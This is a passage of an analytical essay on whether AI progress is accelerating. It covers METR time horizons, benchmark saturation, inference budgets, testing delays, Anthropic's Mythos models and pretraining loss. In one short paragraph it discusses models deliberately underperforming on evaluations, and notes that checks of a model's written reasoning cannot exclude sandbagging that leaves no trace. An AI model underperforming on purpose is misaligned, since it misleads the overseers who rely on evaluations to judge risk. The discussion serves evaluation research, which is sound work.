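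METR's revision had a milder effect of this kind. The doubling time for models released since 2023 fell from 165 days on the original suite to 131 on the new one. This raised estimated growth from 4.6-fold to 6.9-fold a year, although the models had not changed. The estimated horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. METR thought the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty and that the new trend therefore measured something slightly different.

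Mixing results from the two suites would have exaggerated growth further. In METR's comparison, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes on the original suite (its earlier paper reported 110) and 121 on the new one. GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes on the original and 214 on the new one. The improvement from o3 to GPT-5 was thus 1.5-fold on the original suite and 1.8-fold on the new one. Comparing o3's 94 minutes on the original suite with GPT-5's 214 on the new one would give a 2.3-fold improvement.

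The remedy is to run old models on the new test. METR did this for 14 of 33 models, but some of the others were no longer available and the oldest would have needed different software. It had to keep the old figures for models from before 2023. The doubling time since 2019 was still about 196 days, so the revision changed the recent trend much more than the long-run one.

Readers tended to treat the revision as news about AI. The essay *METR time horizons now 10x year* took it as confirmation that progress had sped up since 2024. That conclusion was reasonable, but the old suite already supported it, with a doubling time of 109 days since 2024, or about tenfold growth a year. The new suite shortened the doubling time to 89 days, and this additional speed-up is the part that could come from the choice of tasks.

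### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR again raised the upper limit of what its tests can measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes tasks that would take people far longer than the earlier ones, as well as more open-ended work. The full title of METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

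*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can finish, their time horizon, doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate, about tenfold a year, the horizon would grow from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February to 40 hours in about six months. Week-long tasks by November are therefore unsurprising if growth was steady, and Cotra was right that 24 hours was too low.

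Whether the November doubling time of 3.6 months counts as an acceleration depends on the comparison. METR's first paper gave about seven months for 2019 to 2025, so the pace has nearly doubled since then. But the January suite gave 4.3 months for models since 2023 and 2.9 months for those since 2024. Compared with those figures, the November result suggests that fast growth continued, with little sign of a further speed-up. Newsroom America's article says that the original chart showed a doubling every four months. A reader who trusted that number would miss the acceleration since the first paper.

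The new tasks also included some that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America reports that they considered none of the designs useful. In another, models assessed philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

A verdict of "none useful" can hide progress that falls short of the bar, just as a test that is too easy hides progress at the top. METR rated the best designs from a year earlier "clearly below the bar" and those from newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". The second rating seems inconsistent with the report that none were useful, but it does show that the models had improved. Two coarse ratings can't establish how fast they improved, let alone whether the rate changed. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to check.

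### From time horizons to research ability

The 3.6-month doubling time in the November update comes mainly from tasks that software can check, which are also the easiest to train for. It does not show that AI's ability to do research doubles at that rate. Choosing what to investigate is harder to reward, and it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

Progress on checkable work can speed up research much less than the trend suggests. If such work takes up 40% of a researcher's time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job takes 64% as long as before, so research speeds up by a factor of about 1.6. Making the same work a hundred times faster would raise that factor only to about 1.7.

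Some evidence suggests that the trend extends to less tidy work. Kwa and colleagues found that "messy" features of tasks, such as unclear feedback, lowered AI systems' performance more than people's, but that models improved at a similar rate on messy and neat tasks. Models might therefore reach the same performance on messy tasks, only later. But METR scored even the messy tasks automatically, so the results do not show how quickly research judgement is improving.

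The gap is much larger in companies' internal data. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares an extrapolation of METR's chart with horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The extrapolation put the 80% success horizon of the best models at 26.7 hours in September 2026. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes on real work. The ratios fell to 33 and 41 when Naam compared the same models.

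These ratios probably exaggerate the gap. The 26.7 hours is a projection from the Epoch Capabilities Index rather than a measurement, and a horizon at 80% success depends heavily on how many requests are impossible. If 15% of employees' requests are impossible as written, a model has to complete 94% of the rest to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% are impossible, no model can have an 80% horizon.

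Naam's stronger evidence is that OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than the extrapolation did. Impossible requests could also explain some of this difference, since they limit how high the internal horizon can go. But the internal figures still deserve a good deal of weight in judging whether AI is speeding up research, because they come from the work in question. Hong's finding that no model met Epoch AI's standard for its own staff is consistent with these figures.

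### AI research tests that models have outgrown

AI developers also test whether their models could automate AI research, partly to decide which safeguards a model needs. They often use short, checkable tasks. A model that fails these tasks surely cannot run a research programme, so failure is reassuring. A pass is much harder to interpret, because research also requires abilities they don't test.

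RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that METR includes in its suite, shows how quickly a test can become too easy to measure further progress. Opus 4.5 already passed one of the five tasks every time and averaged 25% on the other four. Opus 4.6 averaged about 97% on those four. When METR asked about the jump, Anthropic said it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR considered the scores legitimate because Opus 4.6 also did particularly well on similar optimisation tasks in Anthropic's own tests of AI research ability.

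Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model could automate most AI research, and that a model with this ability would pass the test 98% of the time. A pass raises the chance to 35% if only 20% of less capable models pass, but to only 11% once 90% of them do. At that point a failure would still lower the chance to about 2%, but leading models have stopped failing.

Once a model reaches a test's ceiling, the test gives the same result whether the next model is slightly or vastly better. Most of Anthropic's benchmarks were already too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely. Developers can build harder tasks in advance, but at the recent pace of progress these do not last long. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, they will reach a test's ceiling in less than eleven months even if its hardest tasks start out eight times as long as the best model can manage.

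## Weak testing and late testing of capable models

A test that is hard enough can still miss progress if testers don't bring out what a model can do, or if they test the model months after its developer started using it. Both problems usually hide acceleration, but a change in testing methods can also cause a false alarm.

### Scores as lower bounds

Unless test answers leaked or the model exploited a loophole, a score shows only that the model can do at least that well. A model that fails a task might have succeeded with a clearer prompt, a better tool, another attempt or more computing time. This idea comes from work around 2023 on "post-training enhancements", which improve a finished model's results without retraining it.

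In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how the computing budget affects models' test results. They gave six OpenAI and Anthropic models larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks. When the record of a model's work grew too long, the model summarised the earlier part and carried on. A model could submit up to 999 answers in each run, and on most of the benchmarks one correct answer was enough to pass.

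| Benchmark | Usual budget per run | Enlarged budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many subjects) | 64,000 tokens | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

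The FrontierMath result is based on only 12 problems, so the average gain, which varied widely between models, was about one and a half problems. Testers already allow large budgets on the two software tests, so the small gains there do not mean that budgets are unimportant. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which draws on the same research, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved results on those two tests by about 25%. On HealthBench, where a model has no good way to check its own work, extra tokens made almost no difference.

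Allowing repeated answers raised scores by between 6 points on FrontierMath and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam. Some of this gain came from feedback rather than hidden ability. In half the runs, the models were told whether each answer was correct, and their scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by 25 points, compared with 9 in the other runs. A model that is told its answer is wrong can keep trying other plausible ones. A programmer's AI agent often gets such feedback by running the code, but a researcher choosing what to investigate does not, so a score based on the best of many answers can overstate how well a model would do at that kind of work.

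Token budgets can affect time horizons even more. On a set of narrow cybersecurity tasks, AISI raised the limit per task from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. One recent model's 80% time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and the estimate for the best models rose from about 2 hours to 14.

Longer tasks need more tokens. If an agent uses 2 million tokens for each hour a task would take a human, a limit of 2.5 million stops every model at tasks of about 75 human minutes, however capable the model is. AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model AISI tested could finish it with a limit below 30 million tokens.

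Small budgets hold back newer models the most. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models in McFadyen and colleagues' experiment stopped improving early, while the later ones generally continued to gain. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, the recent trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* gives the doubling times as 40 to 50 days with the larger budget and 67 to 91 with the smaller one. At the midpoints of those ranges, the horizon grows about 280-fold a year with the larger budget and about 25-fold with the smaller one. The difference comes entirely from the testers' choice of budget, though such rates may not last or apply to other kinds of work.

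Fifty million tokens may not be enough either. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found gains of up to 59% between 10 million and 100 million tokens, with no sign of levelling off.

A model could also underperform on purpose. METR judged this unlikely for GPT-5 after using AI to review the model's written reasoning and getting OpenAI's answers to a checklist (METR, *Progress Report June-August 2025*, 2025). But such checks cannot rule out underperformance that leaves no trace in the reasoning.

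### When better testing looks like faster progress

Suppose a tester had given AISI's recent model the small budget in January and the large one in July. Its measured horizon would have risen sixfold in six months, which is 2.6 doublings, or one every ten weeks. This would look like very fast progress even though the model had not changed.

Testers are more likely to make this mistake across two models, by giving a new model better tools or a larger budget and comparing its score with an old model's published score. OpenAI did this in its chart of ARC-AGI-3 results for GPT-6 Astra. In the next table, the newer model's horizons are AISI's estimates for the best models, and the older model's horizons are invented.

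| | Small budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| Older model | 30 minutes | 1 hour |
| Newer model | 2 hours | 14 hours |
| Growth | 4-fold | 14-fold |

The fourfold and 14-fold growth figures are both correct. The first describes progress for users who can afford only short runs, while the second is more relevant to a company that can spend heavily on its own research. A figure of 28-fold growth would be wrong, because it compares the older model on the small budget with the newer one on the large budget.

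Testers have to run the old models again, as they do with a new test. McFadyen and colleagues recommend comparing generations at matched budgets across a wide range, so that readers can see both kinds of growth. This is expensive. Their main experiment had 398 tasks, six models and ten runs per task for each model, or 23,880 runs. *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a summary of AISI's cybersecurity work, puts the average cost of a run with a limit of 50 million tokens at about $10. At that price the experiment would cost about $240,000, and each additional old model would add about $40,000.

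Larger token budgets also bring diminishing returns. AISI found that each doubling of the tokens in its cybersecurity tests raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If a doubling adds three points, gaining 15 points takes 32 times as many tokens.

Even a well-funded tester cannot always rerun old models, because developers withdraw them, as METR found when it revised its suite. Using the same set-up for every model is also not entirely fair, because tools designed around a new model may suit an old one badly. Rerunning the old model with those tools could understate its ability and exaggerate progress, so a careful tester would also run the new model with the old tools.

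### From internal model to published test

Outsiders usually test a model some time after its developer has started using it. Three cases from Anthropic in 2026 show how these delays arise.

| | Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | "Model 2" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | From 24 February | Before 9 June | By 15 July |
| Release | 7 April, to selected partners only | 9 June, Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners | None planned |
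| Outside assessment | METR's time horizon in May | METR's test before release | METR's review on 5 November |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, which describes the model's abilities and risks, gives the dates of the model's internal use and release. Anthropic's staff had an early version for 42 days before the company published the card. The public waited 105 days for a comparable model, Fable 5.

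Outside groups can test a model before its release. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, METR did so with the new model, and its results were consistent with Anthropic's view that the model's research abilities were on the expected trend.

But early access for a few testers doesn't help others, who may be unable to test the full model even after its release. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards. When these detect certain requests, including some about developing leading AI models, a weaker Opus model answers instead. Somebody testing Fable 5 on the design of training systems could therefore be measuring Opus. Anthropic expects the safeguards to leave most AI research unaffected, so the error on a broad benchmark may be small, but it would be largest on the tasks most relevant to AI-driven feedback.

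The delay was longer for Model 2, which Anthropic disclosed in an August risk report covering its models as of 15 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out 113 days after that date. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If so, the public got its first outside warning nearly four months late.

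A published test result can also go out of date without any new release. AISI tested one version of Mythos Preview and later received a newer one. AISI reported that the newer version was the first model to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks, including one that no model had solved before, which it completed in 3 of 10 attempts.

If a model's time horizon doubles every *D* months, a delay of *L* months hides growth by a factor of

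2^(L/D)

With a doubling time of four months, the 42 days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview hid growth by a factor of about 1.3. The 113 days before METR's review would hide a factor of 1.9, and a six-month delay would hide a factor of 2.8. If the doubling time then fell to two months, a six-month delay would hide a factor of 8. A delay therefore hides more growth when progress is faster, which is when the information matters most.

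Late testing compounds the error from weak testing. If a test was six months late and its small budget also made the measured horizon seven times too short, as AISI estimates for the best models, the published figure would be about 20 times too low.

Outsiders see an acceleration late but at its true size if the delay is constant, while a changing delay distorts the rate they measure. Suppose that abilities double every four months and that, over a year, the delay grows from two months to six. Outsiders would see only eight months of progress that year, and the doubling time would appear to be six months. If the delay shrank from six months to two, they would see sixteen months of progress and a doubling time of three months. A company that began releasing its models sooner could therefore appear to be accelerating.

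### What public models leave out

Models that companies never release are missing from the public trend. *Anthropic Risk Report*, a commentary on the August document, notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead of Mythos 5 on Anthropic's internal capability index, the AECI, or roughly a month of progress. Its lead was larger on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, where it scored 62.8% to Mythos 5's 50.3%. Mythos Preview, an older model, outscored Mythos 5 on that test with 54.8%, so a difference of a few points may mean little, but Model 2 led Mythos 5 by 12.5 points. The commentary suggests that Anthropic did not try to give Model 2 a full range of general skills because it was meant for internal use. If so, a general index would understate how much such a model could help with research.

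Internal models also affect the apparent shape of the trend. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the internal models in METR's November assessment do not fit a pattern in which Anthropic's progress jumped once, at Mythos Preview, and then continued at its old pace. The public models alone could support that interpretation, according to Mowshowitz. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 times the earlier pace to about 1.9 times.

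Extra models help because a one-time jump and a faster pace can look alike for a while. Suppose an index had been rising by 15 points a year. After five months, a one-time jump of 6 points would leave the index about 12 points higher, and so would a doubling of the pace with no jump. After nine months, the index would be up by about 17 points with the jump and 22 or 23 with the doubled pace. Public releases could take many months to fill in the later part of the chart.

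The internal models are still weaker evidence than Mowshowitz suggests. The change from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the range of estimates, 1.1 to 2.9, that Lorica reports from different ways of analysing the benchmarks. A jump and a faster pace could also both be real. dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that it fits a jump at Mythos followed by a slope about 1.6 times as steep as before, but warns that the error bars are large enough for the whole pattern to be noise.

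The public ECI also shows Anthropic's progress speeding up in late 2025, as the blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread begun in 2024. That makes it less likely that the break came only from Anthropic's private benchmarks or its choice of internal models. The cause is still uncertain, but nostalgebraist suspects a delayed benefit from training models to reason with RL.

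The main objection to internal scores is that outsiders cannot check them. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the AECI is the only measurement of the speed-up in METR's public report. METR saw much more of Anthropic's data than the public did, which makes invented scores unlikely, but it did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models. Leaked questions, weak grading or a better tool set-up for the latest models could also distort internal scores, as they distort public ones.

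Kinniment and colleagues tested only public models for their November update, so their results cannot confirm the internal scores either. If Anthropic later releases one of the internal models, outsiders can compare its performance with the score on METR's chart. For models that stay internal, a company could let outside testers run their own secret tasks at a fixed budget and publish the results, which would reveal little about how the company had built the model.

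## Jumps in capability indices caused by compute or a new training method

A capability index can also mislead when the tests are sound, the testing is prompt and the progress is real. The index will rise faster than its earlier trend if a company buys far more chips than usual that year or its researchers find a better way to train models, even if AI did none of the research.

### A one-year surge in compute

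In the first section's example, training compute grows 4× a year and algorithmic efficiency 3×, so effective compute grows 12×. Suppose a developer raises its training compute 12× in one year and efficiency still grows 3×. Effective compute then grows 36×. If index scores follow the logarithm of effective compute, the apparent speed-up is

log 36 / log 12 = 1.44

Progress looks 44% faster even though there is no feedback. The next table shows total growth in effective compute since the start, for a one-year surge and for a sustained pace of 36× a year.

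| Year | Steady pace | One-year surge in compute | Lasting speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12× | 36× | 36× |
| 2 | 144× | 432× | 1,296× |
| 3 | 1,728× | 5,184× | 46,656× |

After one year, nobody could tell the surge from the lasting rise in slope shown in the last column. But the surge is a one-off rise in level, and from the second year the developer that had it progresses at the old rate again. It stays three times ahead of the old trend, a lead of about five months that doesn't grow.

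The same surge makes progress look faster when it is measured over a shorter period. If the extra threefold compute arrives within two months instead of a year, progress in those two months looks 3.7 times as fast as usual. Analysts who compare two models released close together can therefore measure a large acceleration from a single big training run.

### The break in 2024

The best-documented bend in the trend came with the first reasoning models. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier data on four measures and checked how well each curve predicted the next six months. The measures were the ECI, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning problems.

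On the first three measures, the best predictions came from a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and was steeper. Other upward-bending curves did nearly as well on individual measures, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. Companies now release models more often, which can make progress look faster, but the conclusions held when the analysts adjusted for this.

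WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, as a single straight line fitted its results best. The test allows a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent RL training has not focused on such conditions. Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so its analysis could have missed an acceleration.

Epoch AI tentatively links the acceleration to reasoning models. But within the same few months, developers did more reinforcement learning, models began to write out their reasoning, and models used more computing power for each answer, so the timing alone doesn't show how much each change contributed. The three measures that sped up also mostly test programming and mathematics, so other abilities may not have accelerated as much.

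The timing makes AI-driven feedback an unlikely cause. Even o3, released in April 2025, had a time horizon of under two hours. The models available in 2024 could help with small pieces of code but could hardly have doubled the pace of research.

### Why a boost from RL may fade

Reinforcement learning (RL) at first used a tiny share of training compute. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI scaling, points out that a developer could increase RL compute by a factor of 10 or 100 before doubling the total compute used to train a model. During that period, RL compute can grow much faster than the developer's supply of chips. Once it takes up a large share of the training budget, it can grow only as fast as the budget does.

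Suppose pretraining compute grows 4× a year, and RL compute starts at 1% of it and grows 40× a year until the two are equal.

| Year | Pretraining compute | RL compute | Growth in RL compute | Growth in total compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1 | – | – |
| 1 | 400 | 40 | 40× | 4.4× |
| 2 | 1,600 | 1,600 | 40× | 7.3× |
| 3 | 6,400 | 6,400 | 4× | 4× |

If every tenfold increase in RL compute adds the same number of points to a reasoning test, the yearly gain from RL falls by about 60% in the third year. The earlier gains remain, so the trend line ends up higher but no steeper than before. Growth in total training compute would also have looked almost normal in the first year, because a 40-fold increase in RL compute raised it only from 4× to 4.4×.

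The argument is sound, but applying it requires knowing when the boost ends, and developers rarely publish how they divide their compute. For a few models, such as xAI's Grok 4, RL compute had probably almost caught up with pretraining compute by mid-2025. On the simplest version of the argument, progress should have slowed soon afterwards. METR's time horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months in November 2026, so either most developers were still scaling RL up to match pretraining or something else had replaced RL as the source of the boost. That could be larger or better pretraining, as OpenAI's data on pretraining loss suggest.

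### Whether models simply spend more on each task

Ord thinks the computing power that reasoning models use for each answer is a bigger problem for AI companies. A company pays for training once, but it pays for longer answers every time somebody uses the model. If recent gains came mostly from spending more on each task, they would end when AI became as expensive as the people it replaces.

The cost of running AI agents has risen, but much of the increase is due to longer tasks, which also cost more when people do them. The better measure is the cost of the AI's work divided by what a person would cost for the same task. In METR's public data, this ratio was about 3% for leading models on successful tasks near their 50% horizon, and it had not risen as the horizons grew longer.

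With no limit on spending, the time horizon has doubled about every three months since 2024. When a success counts only if it costs less than 1/32 as much as human labour, the doubling time is 3.0 to 3.3 months. If the trend depended on increasingly expensive attempts, this cap should have slowed it sharply.

These figures have weaknesses. Models may succeed mainly on the cheaper tasks of a given length, and METR used different tools for different models. The prices are also what customers pay, which may differ from the developer's costs. Still, the figures are decent evidence against the idea that AI progress since 2024 came from spending more per task. They have little bearing on training compute, since a developer can spend ten times as much on training a model without making it more expensive to run.

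### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Opus 4.6. Anthropic looks for acceleration by fitting two straight lines to the scores of models that set a new record on its internal index, the AECI, and dividing the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio depends heavily on the breakpoint, where the lines meet. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on the jump, gives the slopes for two of the three breakpoints that Anthropic tried.

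| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points a year) | Later slope (points a year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

When the break is placed at Opus 4.6, the later slope depends on little more than two models released 61 days apart. The essay estimates their scores from Anthropic's chart as about 153 and 161, a gain of eight points. That is a rate of 48 points a year, about three times the earlier slope. If Anthropic had announced the second model a month later, the ratio would have been 2.0. If that model's true score were 2.5 points lower, which is within the margin of error, the ratio would have been 2.1.

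Anthropic tested the result by leaving out groups of benchmarks and models. It also recalculated the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. The upward bend remained, but its size varied a great deal.

The essay also calculated what would happen if the new pace continued. It converted the 4.28 ratio into 2.9 doublings of the time horizon, which would raise Opus 4.6's 12 hours to 87. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by a statistical consultant, related time horizons directly to AECI scores and predicted only about 40 hours. If the time horizon doubled every month from 87 hours, it would reach 11,136 hours by the end of 2026, or more than five years of full-time work. The essay considered this scenario unlikely, and in November leading models were finishing tasks that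 take a person only about a working week.

### Rival explanations

Anthropic's main explanation, that people had made the advances without significant help from AI, rests on interviews. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently delivered a major piece of research. When Anthropic followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than staff had thought, or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified, and staff had taken the result for a discovery. Anthropic concedes that it checked mainly the positive claims, so it could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

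The jump also could not show what Mythos Preview itself would do for research, because any AI help in building it must have come from earlier models. Its own effect on research, if any, would appear in later models.

Todd considers four explanations for the jump: chance, an unusually large increase in training compute, general skills at long tasks that make further progress easier, and AI making researchers much more productive. Todd finds chance and compute the most plausible. If Todd's estimate of how much AI was helping researchers is right, that help would make overall progress only about 1.2 times as fast, which is too little to produce the jump.

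Price is the best public clue to the model's size. Todd notes that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much as Anthropic's previous best model, which suggests it was about five times larger. If Anthropic trained it on the same amount of data, it would have needed about five times the compute. At the growth rates in this section's first example, a fivefold increase in compute within two months would put a model almost seven months ahead of trend. Mythos Preview was about five months ahead, so extra compute could account for the whole jump. But a company can charge more for reasons other than size, and a larger model may also get more training data.

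*Excerpts and Notes on Mythos Model Card* observes that Mythos invented facts much less often and did far better on tests of factual memory, such as SimpleQA. The notes treat this improvement as unsurprising in a new, bigger base model, since larger models can store more facts. RL on programming tasks would not obviously have this effect.

Some evidence also counts against the compute explanation. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed from Anthropic's overall supply of chips that training took about 10²⁷ operations. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* notes that this roughly matches Epoch AI's long-run trend in training compute for that date. If so, the run was not unusually large for the industry. It could still have been large for Anthropic if the company's earlier models were below the trend, but nobody outside the company has reliable compute figures for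 them. Anthropic also credits specific research advances, although those advances may have made a larger model worth training.

### Catching up with the industry

Whether a score looks like a jump depends partly on the trend it is compared with. Naam converted Anthropic's scores to the public ECI scale and got about 161 for Mythos Preview. That score was on the industry's trend, although the model was far above Anthropic's own trend.

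Naam's conversion, reportedly done by Claude, has problems. According to the essay, the chart's score for the older Claude 3 Opus did not match the public one. Anthropic had also made a scaling error. It set a later version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 points instead of the original version, which made its first published scores too high. Correcting that would bring Mythos Preview even closer to the industry trend, according to Todd. The error should not affect the slope ratio much, since stretching or shifting the whole scale changes both slopes by the same factor.

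A reader of Todd's article pointed out that Naam's chart uses the same Anthropic data, so it is not an independent test of the model, but it does add a different baseline. Todd notes that Anthropic had been lagging on the ECI, and a lagging company can catch up by improving faster than it did before, even if the industry as a whole does not speed up. Suppose the industry gains 15 points a year and a company that is five points behind catches up in four months. The company gains ten points in that time, twice the industry's pace, but the best score available anywhere is no higher than expected.

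### Observations that separate the causes

The three possible causes of a jump should leave different traces.

| Observation | Extra compute | New training method | AI-driven feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope after the jump | Returns to normal when compute growth does | Returns to normal once developers have fully exploited the method | Stays steeper, and may steepen as better models join the research |
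| New models of the old size | Stay near the old trend | Jump too, if the method works at that size | Also improve faster |
| Compute needed to reach a fixed score | Falls at the usual rate | Drops once | Keeps falling faster than before |
| Tests that improve most | A broad range, including factual memory | Those closest to what the method trains | No distinctive pattern |
| Records of the research | More chips, similar methods | People made the main advances | AI made the advances or brought them forward |

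The compute needed to reach a fixed score would be the most informative of these, but outsiders rarely know it for leading models. The records matter because a new training method would affect the scores in the same way whether AI or people discovered it. A single AI discovery would still raise scores only once. Lasting feedback requires each generation of models to speed up the next round of research.

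The release of Opus 4.7, nine days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, is a good test of the second row. *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7* lists its price as $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens, the same as for Opus 4.6, so the two Opus models were probably similar in size. A line through Anthropic's record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rises 13.6 points a year. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above that line, or about a month ahead of the trend, while Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it.

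Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 came from Anthropic at almost the same time, but only Opus 4.7 kept the old price, and it stayed near the old trend. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, concludes that Mythos Preview was above the trend because of its extra size. The comparison between the two models is the strongest evidence for the compute explanation. It is also evidence against a general speed-up in Anthropic's research, which should have helped both models.

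Opus 4.7 is weaker evidence about what Mythos Preview could do for research, because it came too soon to benefit fully from Mythos Preview. Its score would also be harder to interpret if Anthropic had trained it on text written by that model (distillation). The larger model would then account for part of Opus 4.7's position on the line, and progress at the old size would have been slower than it looked. A new method that works only in very large models would produce the same pattern as extra compute.

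### The models that followed

The steeper slope did not continue in later releases. Mythos 5, released in June, scored 161.29 on the AECI, compared with 158.91 for the best version of Mythos Preview. That is a gain of 2.4 points in 63 days, or about 14 a year, almost exactly the old slope. Anthropic reasoned that if gains had begun to compound, Mythos 5 would have been further above the old trend than Mythos Preview was, but the gap was about the same. Opus 4.8, like Opus 4.7, was on the old trend line.

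Mythos 5.1 followed in September and scored 161.98, compared with 159.46 for Mythos 5 in the same calculation. That gain of 2.5 points in about three months is also no faster than the old trend. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview's jump was a one-time event that shifted the whole trend line upwards.

This conclusion was reasonable at the time, but the evidence was imprecise. Mythos 5's score fell from 161.29 to 159.46 between June and September only because Anthropic had recalculated the index with new data. That 1.83-point drop is more than half the size of the gains in question. The 95% confidence interval for Mythos 5.1 ran from 158.2 to 169.0, a range of 10.8 points, which is over nine months of progress at the old slope.

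METR's later estimate of a lasting speed-up of about 1.9 times also drew on Anthropic's internal models. But *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes Anthropic as saying that the internal Model 2 did not show a jump as large as the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

Gains in research skills may also have been larger than the AECI suggested. When METR tested Mythos 5.1 before its release, the model did far better than Fable 5 and Opus 5 on a restricted version of a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR considered this consistent with above-trend progress in skills specific to AI research, though it thought Anthropic might have trained the model on similar tasks. On tests that required more judgement, the model was still below expert level.

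## Pretraining loss curves published by developers

Scores in a capability index combine the effects of pretraining, reinforcement learning and the way testers run a model. Developers can look at pretraining separately by measuring how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. OpenAI and Anthropic published such measurements in late 2026, and OpenAI's curve bends more sharply than any of the capability trends discussed so far.

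### What pretraining loss measures

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" as an example. A tester shows the model "I really like" and looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". If that was 50%, the loss for this token is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If it was 10%, the loss is 2.30. The tester does this for all *T* tokens of a text and takes the average:

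L = −(1/T) × Σ ln p(token | all earlier tokens)

Researchers call *L* pretraining loss, cross-entropy or log-perplexity. It also measures compression. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that a model can store a text in fewer bits if it predicts the text well, and that *L* divided by ln 2 is the average number of bits per token.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's figures on 22 November 2026. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main values. The last two columns of the table below follow from the formula.

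| Log-perplexity | What OpenAI associates with it | Typical probability of the correct token | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% | 1.43 |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% | 1.31 |
| 0.76 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics | 47% | 1.10 |
| 0.68–0.70 | Further transformative abilities, not yet reached | 50–51% | 0.98–1.01 |

### A floor instead of a ceiling

Loss does not saturate the way benchmark scores do, because a model can nearly always assign the correct token a somewhat higher probability. But loss does have a floor above zero, because even a perfect model could not predict with certainty which of several sensible names a programmer will choose for a variable.

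Nobody knows where the floor is. Pachocki acknowledged this, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, and warned that near the floor a tiny drop in loss may bring a large gain in intelligence. A standard scaling law shows why:

L = L₀ + k / E^α

Here L₀ is the floor, E is effective compute, and *k* and α are constants. With α = 0.15, chosen for illustration, the same drop of 0.08 requires very different increases in effective compute.

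| Assumed floor | From 0.99 to 0.91 | From 0.76 to 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.3× | 3.6× |
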